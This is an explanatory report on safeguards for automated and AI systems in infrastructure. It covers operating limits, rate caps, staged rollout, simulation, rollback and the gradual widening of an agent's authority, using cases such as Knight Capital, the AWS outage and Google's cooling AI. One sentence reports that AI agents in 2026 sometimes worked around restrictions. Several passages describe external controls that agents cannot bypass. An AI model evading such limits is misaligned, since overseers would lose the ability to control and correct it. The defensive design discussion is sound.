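Some systems avoid both the countdown and the sudden handover by letting the person act first. One is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on the F-16 fighter jet in 2014. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious.

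The system stores a digital map of the terrain and continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery. As long as that path clears the ground, the pilot keeps full control. When almost no time remains to avoid a crash, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. Markers on the pilot's display move together shortly before the system acts, and the pilot can override it.

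In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out during a hard turn, and his jet dived toward the ground. His instructor repeatedly radioed him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. A veto window or the option to take over would not have helped him, because he couldn't respond.

The designers' aims were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid impeding the pilot, and to avoid collisions. Acting late serves the second aim. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low, and a system that pulled up five seconds early would often interrupt pilots who were about to turn away themselves. If the system waits until a capable pilot would already have acted, an activation nearly always means the pilot needs help. However, waiting leaves very little margin if the system's map or prediction is wrong.

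Studies of pilots' trust suggest that this restraint mattered. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do, and on training and demonstrations that had shown them the system was reliable.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of research on Auto-GCAS in service. The pilots generally accepted and trusted the system, though with some healthy skepticism, and reports of lives saved strengthened their trust. They didn't think an activation would damage their reputation, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The warning markers could change how pilots flew, for example if pilots used them to judge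 how low they could go.

In *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), the two groups reported similar trust in the system, but the novices reported a greater potential for complacency. All three studies relied on what pilots said, so they don't show whether any of them flew less carefully.

Infrastructure companies could copy the principle where they know both the last safe moment to act and the right emergency action. Protective relays already work this way. Auto GCAS has an advantage because flying away from the ground is almost always the right response to an imminent crash. No single action is as dependable on a power grid. Even load shedding, which worked as designed in the Iberian blackout, was the wrong remedy for high voltage.

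## Limits, staged changes and rollback

A company can let software act quickly, even when no single emergency action is nearly always right, if people decide beforehand what the software may do. For example, engineers might let grid software adjust a voltage target by up to 1%, at most three times an hour, and only while every line is in service. The software can make these changes without waiting for approval. A separate controller rejects any command outside the limits and alerts an engineer.

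Something other than the automation has to enforce its operating limits. If the only limit is a line in the software's own code, the fault that produces a bad action may also disable the limit. Companies should also enforce limits on AI agents from outside the agent, because agents in 2026 sometimes worked around restrictions.

| Device | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions and ranges | A command outside the list or range | The controller rejects it |
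| Rate cap | Too many changes, or too large a total change, in a set period | Further changes stop |
| Staged rollout | A new change is ready | The change goes to a small part of the system first and spreads if that part stays healthy |
| Simulation before execution | The software proposes an action | A model estimates the effects, and risky actions go to a person |
| Automatic rollback | Measurements get worse after a change | The system returns to its earlier state |
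| Safe fallback | The automation fails or leaves its tested conditions | Equipment switches to a simple, prearranged state |

Two well-documented failures show what these devices can catch.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012.

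In the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg afterward.

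When orders with that setting arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short.

Knight's staff had chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, didn't display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The router kept trading while engineers searched for the cause.

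### Amazon's empty address list

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began late on October 19, 2025, in software that manages internet addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the DNS Planner regularly creates a plan listing the addresses where other software can reach DynamoDB, a database that many Amazon services depend on. Three independent copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans, so that one copy can fail without stopping the others.

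That night one Enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional address, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan, which the slow one overwrote with its older plan. The faster Enactor then ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one now in use. This emptied the address list at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and the automation couldn't repair it.

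Engineers had found the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but other services had problems until the following afternoon.

### Permitted actions and ranges

Restricting software to a short list of actions can reduce harm even if nobody checks each action. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) caused five kinds of fault in a test version of a social network. When an AI model could immediately run whatever repair it wrote, the repairs degraded 25.6% of the services that the fault hadn't affected. When the model had to choose among five types of action, such as restarting a service or limiting its traffic, the figure fell to 14.2%.

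A list of permitted actions doesn't help when a permitted action is harmful in the circumstances. Deleting an old plan was normal for an Enactor. A limit on the result, such as a rule that no change may leave a working service without an address, would have caught the error. At Knight, the equivalent rule would have prohibited the router from trading more shares than the customer ordered. The SEC noted that Knight had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

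The check also has to run at the moment the system acts. Amazon's Enactor compared the two plans, but the result was out of date by the time it acted.

### Caps on the rate and number of changes

A rate cap limits the damage that software can do before anyone understands the fault. If Knight had allowed at most 100 trades per customer order, the 212 orders could have produced no more than 21,200 trades, about 0.5% of the actual number. A proportional loss would have been about $2.4 million.

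Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to enforce the limit. The account also held positions from other sources, so an automatic stop might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading.

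Caps can also block a good response to an unusual event. A cap based on ordinary days could have stopped T-Mobile's antenna adjustments during the winter storm, when customers most needed them. One solution is to let an engineer raise the cap temporarily.

A cap on the number of changes wouldn't have prevented the first part of Amazon's outage, because a single deletion caused it. A cap could have helped later that morning. Health checks on the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began failing even where the equipment was healthy, so automatic failover took working capacity out of service. Engineers had to switch off the failover to get the capacity back. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove.

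### Trial on a small part of the system

In a staged rollout, a change reaches a few devices first, and engineers or software look for problems before extending it. Whether this reveals a fault depends on how many devices the fault affects. If it affects a share *f* of them, the chance that a trial on *n* randomly chosen devices includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a fault affects 1% of routers, a trial on ten routers has about a 10% chance of including an affected router, and a trial on 100 has a 63% chance.

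Knight installed its code in stages, but the trading program that used it began only on August 1, so the earlier stages hadn't tested the code on that program's orders. If Knight had first sent those orders to a single server, it would have had a one-in-eight chance of picking the faulty one. Having a second technician compare all eight servers would have been an easier and more reliable check.

Success in early stages can also give false confidence. In July 2022 the Canadian carrier Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. According to the *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, published by Canada's telecom regulator, the CRTC, Rogers initially rated the upgrade high-risk. After the earlier phases went well, an algorithm lowered the rating of the sixth to "Low", and staff no longer had to get higher-level approval or test the change in a laboratory.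 In that phase they removed a filter, and a flood of routing information overwhelmed the core routers. More than 12 million customers lost service in an outage that lasted over 24 hours.

The earlier phases provided evidence only about the kinds of change made in them, so a company that loosens limits as evidence accumulates needs evidence about the kind of change it plans to allow. Bilal and colleagues propose scoring a change by how much of the network it could affect, how much it differs from changes known to be safe, and how little of it the tests cover. Repeated success with other kinds of change would not lower that score.

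A network can be unsafe halfway through a rollout even if both the old and new configurations are safe. For example, two routers with different versions of a plan may send traffic back and forth between them. Engineers therefore have to check the mixtures of old and new configurations that will occur during the rollout, as well as the final state.

### Simulation before execution

Cai and colleagues also tested a system called GuardedAct, which tries each proposed repair in a simplified copy of the network. The copy replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair and estimates the effects over the next 60 seconds. This adds about eight seconds per action.

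| Arrangement | Trials recovered within 5 minutes | Unaffected services degraded | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any repair, run immediately | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Five types of action, run immediately | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| Five types of action, simulated first | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

The gain in safety is large for a delay of eight seconds. But the recovery times probably don't include a realistic wait for human approval, since a ten-minute wait would miss the five-minute deadline.

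Unlike software that only screens an action for signs of danger, GuardedAct also considers whether people could undo it. It calculates

confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*).

*B* is the action's "blast radius", the estimated harm to the services that depend on its target, weighted towards busier services. *B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for that incident. *r* is how easily people can reverse that type of action, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration. Actions that score at least 0.6 run automatically. A restart with half the maximum blast radius scores 0.55, so it goes to a person.

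The formula has two weaknesses. Returning to an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.90, so it runs automatically no matter how much harm the simulation predicts. The score also compares actions only with one another, so one catastrophic proposal can make a bad one look acceptable.

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to under 2%, but also raised the share of actions sent to people from 5% to 80% and lowered the recovery rate from 94% to 65%.

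A simulation can also omit whatever causes the real failure. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes a complete map of how services depend on one another and can approve a harmless-looking repair to the wrong service. A model of Knight's router with eight identical servers would have shown nothing wrong, and a simulation of Amazon's software would have revealed the fault only if it reproduced the unusual delay.

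### Why reversibility matters more than speed

The harm from a wrong action depends on how long it lasts and what remains after someone undoes it. If *k* is the harm per minute, *d* the minutes until someone or something detects the mistake, *u* the minutes needed to undo it, and *P* the permanent damage, then

harm = *k* × (*d* + *u*) + *P*.

Rollback can stop further losses, but it doesn't repair physical damage. Suppose software switches network traffic to the wrong route, which costs $2,000 a minute. If monitoring detects the mistake in three minutes and the old route is restored one minute later, the total loss is $8,000. But if a wrong switching action on a power grid overloads a transformer and does $5 million of damage, returning the switches to their earlier positions doesn't repair the transformer.

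If 1% of actions are wrong, the average harm per action is $80 for the route and at least $50,000 for the transformer. An approval that costs $2,000 in delay is therefore a waste for the route but can easily be worthwhile for the transformer. Making the software ten times faster would not change either average.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, allows an agent to act alone only if people can reverse the action, such as cutting off a user's session. The agent needs human authorization to wipe data. It also has to supply a script that reverses each action it proposes.

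Sorting actions into reversible and irreversible can be hard, because undoing a command doesn't always undo its effects. Knight could have switched off its order router at any time, but that would not have canceled the trades it had already made. An engineer can reconnect an isolated network router within seconds, but can't put through an emergency call that failed in the meantime.

### When rollback fails

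Automatic rollback typically starts when a measurement, such as the error rate, crosses a threshold soon after a change, so it misses harm that appears later or that nobody measures. It also depends on the earlier state still being safe.

Rollback made Knight's losses grow faster. Engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. The old code, Power Peg, had been harmless only while no orders activated it. Customers' orders were still arriving with the reused setting, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

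Other systems may have reacted to the fault by the time someone corrects it. Amazon's cloud uses management software that must regularly renew a "lease" on each physical server before it can start new work there. Those renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the software tried to renew a very large number of leases at once. In what AWS calls "congestive collapse", the attempts took so long that they timed out, and the retries lengthened the queue.

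The engineers had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. This system needed another three hours of work after the original fault was corrected, and a backlog of network settings then delayed recovery further.

The same problem arises when an AI agent works across company boundaries. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves capacity in another network and then changes its plan. Restoring the agent's own records doesn't release the reservation, so the agent needs a compensating action (one that offsets the earlier action), in this case a cancellation. If the agent repeats a request because the first reply got lost, it needs to reuse the original identifier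 so that the other network doesn't reserve the capacity twice.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes rollback as the hardest of its six kinds of intervention to support, partly because every system the agent can change has to offer compensating actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews research in which returning agents to a saved state led to double payments. It also warns that a rewound agent can conflict with other agents that kept running in the meantime.

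Rollback can also depend on the system that has failed. BIV, a Canadian business newspaper, reports that Rogers' operations center had no backup connection through another carrier during the 2022 outage. Staff lost access to critical equipment and had to travel to remote sites.

### A fallback state that is safe for the whole network

When software can't correct a problem, it can switch to a simpler state that people have chosen in advance. For Knight, that would have meant sending no more orders. The SEC found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. For Amazon, a suitable fallback might have been the last working address list. Some addresses could have been out of date, but most would probably have worked.

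A safeguard that protects a machine can endanger the people who depend on it. Routers at the Australian carrier Optus used the manufacturer's default overload limits. On November 8, 2023, a surge of routing information exceeded those limits, and about 90 routers disconnected themselves from the core network, according to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. The Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* reports that at least 2,697 emergency calls failed.

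Rogers's core routers, by contrast, had no overload limit, and the report to the regulator concluded that one could have prevented the failure. Each router needs a limit to protect it, but the company also has to consider what happens if every router reaches its limit at once. A cap on how many routers could disconnect together might have kept part of Optus's network running, provided that those still connected could handle the surge.

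### Safeguards that grow with an AI agent's authority

Several 2026 proposals for AI agents in network and cloud operations combine these safeguards. Bilal and colleagues, for example, propose an "operational assurance contract" for each level of autonomy. It specifies which tools the agent may use, what evidence it must gather, which independent checks it must pass, and how people can undo its changes.

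| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence required | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search and summarize | Links to sources | Restricted access and a cap on queries |
| Analyst | Also run diagnostic queries | Rival explanations tested against data | Rules for when to stop and call a person |
| Planner–executor | Also propose changes and carry out approved safe ones | The exact change, its risks and a way to reverse it | Independent checks, staged rollout and rollback |
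| Closed loop | Act continuously within a narrow range | Continuous measurements and proof of recovery | Automatic rollback, constant monitoring and regular audits |

The agent must not be able to bypass the checks. *AOI* (2026) describes a cloud-operations agent that meets this requirement by dividing the work among three components. One observes but can't run commands, another investigates but can't change anything, and a third can run only commands on a strict list. A misleading log entry might still cause a wrong diagnosis, but it couldn't add a command to the list.

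Erman and colleagues add that a fallback mode must never silently weaken the safeguards. If the service that checks an agent's permissions goes down, for example, the agent might do a few low-risk tasks under a recent saved policy, but it shouldn't continue as if it had passed the check.

There are many designs for these arrangements but much less evidence that they work. Bilal and colleagues found 13 operational systems built on language models that researchers had evaluated. Only five could propose or make changes, and none had been tested on the whole sequence of proposal, independent checking, execution and rollback. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) likewise finds that the evidence for safeguards such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. In GuardedAct's trials, 90% of attempted rollbacks succeeded, compared with 55% when the AI's repairs ran unchecked.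 A 10% failure rate is still high for a company that relies on rollback instead of approval.

### Conditions that nobody foresaw

The main objection to operating limits is that people set them for conditions they can imagine. Sharma and Pursiainen warn about AI in events that its designers never modeled, and their warning applies equally to the people who write the limits. Optus had rehearsed losing its network in one Australian state, but iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reports that it had no plan for losing the whole network.

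Companies also tend to design limits around their most recent failure. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes. Knight tightened the controls on that system without considering whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticized it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand".

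The objection is strongest against limits that list known causes. Limits on results are more robust because nobody has to predict the cause. An enforced cap on Knight's total position would have stopped the losses early, whether the fault lay in old code, test data or something else. But Optus's overload limits also applied whatever the cause, and they still cut off the country's emergency callers. A company has to limit a result close to the harm it wants to avoid, such as the number of customers without service.

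Another partial solution is to remove the software's authority to act in unfamiliar conditions. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) recommend defining the conditions in which a system may operate, detecting when it has left them, and switching to a safe fallback. This works only if the system measures something that reveals the unfamiliar condition, so it might not have caught the problem at Knight, where the eighth server looked like the other seven.

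Requiring approval for every action wouldn't remove the problem either, since a reviewer can also fail to foresee a cascade. People do have an advantage once a cascade has begun, because they can improvise. Amazon's engineers worked out a remedy in about two hours for a collapse they had no procedure for. They could do this partly because they had already repaired their internal tools, while Rogers' staff had to drive to the equipment first. A company can prepare for this work, even without predicting the cause, by rehearsing a restart of the whole network with its automation switched off and its usual remote access gone.

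## Widening an automated system's authority step by step

Companies usually start automation with narrow limits and widen them as it proves reliable. In a common sequence, the software first runs alongside the operators without advising or acting, then advises them, then acts on their approval, then acts unless they veto the action, and finally acts alone. It makes sense to apply the sequence to one kind of action at a time, because software ready to restart a failed monitoring program by itself may still need approval to reroute power.

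### Five steps and the evidence they produce

The table sets out one workable arrangement. The division of responsibility will vary between companies.

| Step | Evidence the company collects | Who decides on promotion to the next step | What causes demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | The software's proposals, what operators did instead, and an expert verdict on each disagreement | The control-room manager, with the operators | Poor results send the software back to its developers |
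| Advice | What happens when operators follow the advice and when they don't | The engineers responsible for the equipment the software would control | Errors in conditions that the silent trial covered |
| Approval | Rejected proposals, wrong proposals that reviewers missed, and the share of planted errors they catch | A safety manager from outside the project | An approved action has harmful effects that the software didn't predict |
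| Veto | Vetoes, vetoes that came too late, and announcements nobody read | The executive who answers for the service | A wrong action runs, or vetoes become more frequent |
| Alone | Measured results of every action, and a human audit of a sample | No further promotion, but the executive renews the permission at fixed dates | A serious error, a breach of limits, or untested conditions |

The people who built the software want its authority to grow, so they shouldn't decide on the later steps themselves. Operators who might lose work to it have the opposite interest, but they also know the most about where it fails.

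Operators' judgment is fully independent of the software only in the silent step, when they don't see its advice. Once they see the advice, it can sway them, as it did the analysts who worked with an AI agent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is right.

Suppose the software and the operators choose the same action in 920 of 1,000 incidents, and experts side with the operators in 30 of the other 80. The software was then wrong in at least 3% of incidents, and possibly more, because it and the operators could have made the same mistake. The trial also can't show how the network would have responded to the software's differing proposals, because none of them were carried out.

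Some grid software has reached the last step. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, has an AI tool that predicts how much control energy the grid will soon need. Control energy is power that a grid company calls on at short notice to keep supply equal to demand. The tool, which began as a pilot, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators regularly check the results.

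A company doesn't have to take every task that far. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecom, aviation and banking about their use of generative AI in software engineering. They argue that a system's authority should match the testing, containment and human oversight behind it, because too much authority creates risk and too little creates needless friction. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

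### How much a clean record proves

Suppose software has performed *n* actions without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the actions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

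*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 actions without a failure, a company can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A system that takes six actions a day would need 500 days to complete that many. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 actions are too few to show that.

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the software would need about 4,700 actions to support the same 0.1% bound, which adds more than nine months.

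The required failure rate depends on how much harm a wrong action does. In the earlier approval example, each review cost $2,000 in delay. If reviewers stop 60% of wrong actions, a company can calculate the failure rate below which reviews cost more than they save. It can then calculate how long a failure-free record it needs to support that rate.

| Harm from a wrong action | Approval stops paying below | Clean actions needed | Time at six a day |
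|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $50,000 | 6.7% | 45 | 8 days |
| $500,000 | 0.67% | 450 | 75 days |
| $5 million | 0.067% | 4,500 | 2 years |
| $500 million | 0.00067% | 450,000 | 205 years |

A clean record can justify dropping human approval for the first two kinds of action within months. No company can wait long enough to build such a record for the last kind, so a company has to reduce the harm with operating limits, find other evidence, or keep requiring a person's approval.

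Carmakers face the same problem on a larger scale. One software architect told Bosch and colleagues that his driver-assistance systems target a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. By the same rule, showing that rate from experience alone would take 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need about eight years to log those hours, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

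### Updates, new conditions and emergencies

The formula assumes that future actions will resemble past ones, and a software update can break that assumption. If a company updates its software every 90 days, each version performs only about 540 actions at six a day, which supports a bound of 0.56%. Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on recorded incidents. But when the new version takes a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't contain that action's result, so they need a simulator to estimate it.

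Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. How the system performed in summer is weak evidence of how it will handle winter loads, as is its performance on a fully working grid for how it will handle one with a line out of service.

Actions taken during a single event don't count as independent trials. If all of T-Mobile's 30,000 antenna adjustments during the winter storm had been correct, the formula would give a bound of 0.01%, but the company would have learned only how the software behaves in one storm.

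Reliability is hardest to establish for rare emergencies. If one action in 1,000 takes place in an emergency, a record of 3,000 actions without a failure includes about three emergency actions. Three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% in emergencies, even though the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.1%. To support a rate below 1% in emergencies, the company would need about 300 emergency actions without a failure, which would take 137 years at six actions a day.

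Simulated emergencies can supply some of the missing trials if the simulator reproduces the difficulties of real ones. Otherwise, the company can let the software act alone in ordinary conditions and require approval in emergencies. If an emergency leaves no time for approval, a simple protective device that engineers can test thoroughly may be safer than software with a long record in calm conditions.

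The record also includes only the failures that somebody noticed. If monitoring detects half of all failures, the company needs 6,000 apparently clean actions, rather than 3,000, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

### Google's data-center cooling

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google moved its cooling software from advice to direct control in about two years. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed software that recommended ways to save energy. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out by hand. They learned from the software, for example, that spreading the cooling load across more equipment saved energy. But following its advice took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

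The new version collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software chooses the combination that uses the least energy within its safety constraints.

Google gave it eight safeguards. Three apply before an action runs:

- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
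- It checks the chosen actions against constraints that the operators defined, and the data center's own control system then checks them against a separate set.
- The software, which runs in the cloud, stays in constant communication with the equipment on site.

The other five deal with problems during operation:

- Monitoring continuously looks for breaches of the safety constraints.
- After a breach, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
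- The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment.
- Conventional control rules take over if the AI has to stop.
- Operators can override the AI or leave AI control at any time.

When Google gave the software direct control, it also restricted the software to a narrower range of operation and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

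Direct control initially improved cooling efficiency by 12% over the historical baseline, and nine months later the improvement was around 30%. Both figures concern the energy used for cooling, which is only part of a data center's electricity use. Gamble and Gao, who worked on the system, don't report how often operators overrode it or how often it fell back to conventional rules, so the savings don't show how reliable it was.

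Google and DeepMind later tried related software outside Google's data centers. In 2022 they reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites.

This software makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, so it could build up 3,000 decisions in less than 11 days. But successive decisions share the same weather and equipment, so they aren't independent tests. In winter the software surprised the operators by producing colder water than normal, which saved energy. A clean record from the summer wouldn't have covered that behavior. The software also continued to improve with new data, so its early record partly reflected an older version.

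### TenneT's GridOptions

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has kept its GridOptions software at the advice step. The software looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how substations connect them. It works up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans that balance safety against complexity, such as the number of switching operations. Operators choose a plan, or none, and arrange the switching by telephone.

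According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), use of the GridOptions tool has shown that even simple switching strategies could reduce the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. *GridOptions Tool* (2024) reports that the tool's plans significantly improve on the strategies operators already knew.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it. Four completed 11 small tasks without help, and the other four finished with some assistance. The operators' trust averaged 69.2 out of 100. They were positive about AI's potential to support their work, neutral about relying on it, and divided over how much transparency they needed.

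Three operators also rated how easy the tool was to use, giving it an average of 91.7 out of 100. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they did well on the tasks, so the other operators might have given lower ratings. The test didn't include any poor advice from the tool, so it can't show whether the operators would recognize a bad plan. TenneT would need to know this before letting the software act on the operators' approval.

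*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) draws mainly on observations of eight TenneT operators over two half-shifts and conversations with four of them. The operators wanted more accurate and more frequent forecasts. The existing ones came out every one to three hours, were soon out of date, and didn't explain why a problem would occur. Operators checked forecasts against other systems before deciding, because they were responsible for the outcome.

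During one of these shifts, the load on part of the grid rose to 110% of its limit, an overload the forecast had not shown. When the load reached 120%, the operator tested two ways to reroute the power in a simulator, and neither was enough. He then isolated a section of the grid, which relieved the overload but left the grid less able to withstand another failure, and arranged for two power producers to change their output. GridOptions relies on the same forecasts, so it would have had no overload to plan for, and trusting it more would not have helped the operator.

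Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) conclude in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that operators need different help at different times. A day ahead, when forecasts disagree, operators need to explore several possible problems without committing to a plan. Within the day, they need a set of plans that still work if conditions change somewhat. In real time, they need one effective plan quickly.

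The researchers propose letting operators restrict the search to particular substations or regions, request their own calculations, and receive a warning when a plan stops working. Operators could then direct the software while still making the final choice. These proposals are the researchers' interpretation of what operators need. Two TenneT experts reviewed the finished design, but no operators did. One expert, the tool's lead engineer, thought the software should ideally run by itself once someone had set its constraints.

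Google's operators asked for less manual work, but neither study reports that operators asked for GridOptions to act by itself. The difference may come more from the tasks than from the operators' attitudes. Google's software makes frequent small adjustments, and conventional rules can take over if it fails. On the grid, even routine switching requires coordination with staff on site, because it can endanger people doing maintenance nearby. Software that switched equipment by itself would need reliable information about where those people were.

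Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include a TenneT researcher, write that GridOptions can move to more advanced forms of cooperation only after it has demonstrated reliability, robustness and explainability. They don't specify a failure rate or number of trials, so TenneT would still have to turn this principle into a test. They also say the tool needs a way to measure the uncertainty of its own results.

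Technical problems, as well as trust, limit wider use. NESO reports that existing software of this kind is too slow for planning within a day, especially when it uses detailed simulations, and that it has minimal interfaces and connects poorly to control-room systems. TenneT continues to invest in the approach. A case study by LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, lists machine-learning tools for choosing grid connections among TenneT's measures against congestion.

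### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Individual users can widen an AI agent's authority without a formal company decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

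Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the period between the agent starting work and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, with new users approving each action in advance and experienced ones letting the agent work and stepping in when needed.

This could be calibrated trust, if users learned which tasks the agent does well, let it run on those, and watched it more closely on others. But the study doesn't compare users' choices with the agent's error rate on each kind of task, so it can't show that they relied on it for the tasks it does well.

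Another possibility is that some users switched off the approval prompts simply because they had grown tired of them. The rise in interruptions counts against this as the whole explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less. However, Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. An AI model sorted the interruptions into these categories.

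Selection could produce the rise in automatic approval even if no user changed their behavior. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically and the other 800 never do. If all of the 200 reach 750 sessions but only 300 of the 800 do, the share rises from 20% to 40%. The study covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the average new user from the start.

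The switch to automatic approval probably isn't the only reason for the rise in interruptions. If it were, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns under automatic approval and only 1% under manual approval. Experienced users probably also interrupt more within each kind of session, or do different work.

These figures are therefore good evidence that experienced users supervise differently, but weak evidence that they do it well. To distinguish the explanations, researchers could follow the same users over time and check whether they let the agent run mainly on tasks where it rarely fails.

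Results from coding may not carry over to control rooms, because programmers can usually test the agent's work before releasing it, while an operator may see the effects of a switching action only on the live grid. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to take a different form, where work is harder to check.

### Taking authority back

Reducing the software's authority should be easier than widening it. Any operator on shift should be able to reduce it immediately, while restoring it should require the same evidence and sign-off as before. An unnecessary reduction usually causes some delay, but leaving faulty software in control can do serious harm.

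Software can fail occasionally even if it is as reliable as the company thought. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 actions is about 10%, but the chance of two or more is only about 0.5%. A company might therefore investigate after one harmless failure and reduce the software's authority after a second. It should reduce that authority immediately after a single serious failure, because waiting for better statistics would risk another.

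After a failure, the reduction in a system's authority can be limited to the actions and conditions that the failure calls into question. For example, software that misjudges the load on underground cables might lose the authority to switch those cables but still be allowed to restart monitoring programs. A broader reduction makes sense if nobody knows the cause or if the software exceeded its operating limits.

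Software can also hand individual decisions back to a person when it is uncertain. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops can prevent mistakes, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Handing back uncertain decisions also gives no protection when the software is confident but wrong.

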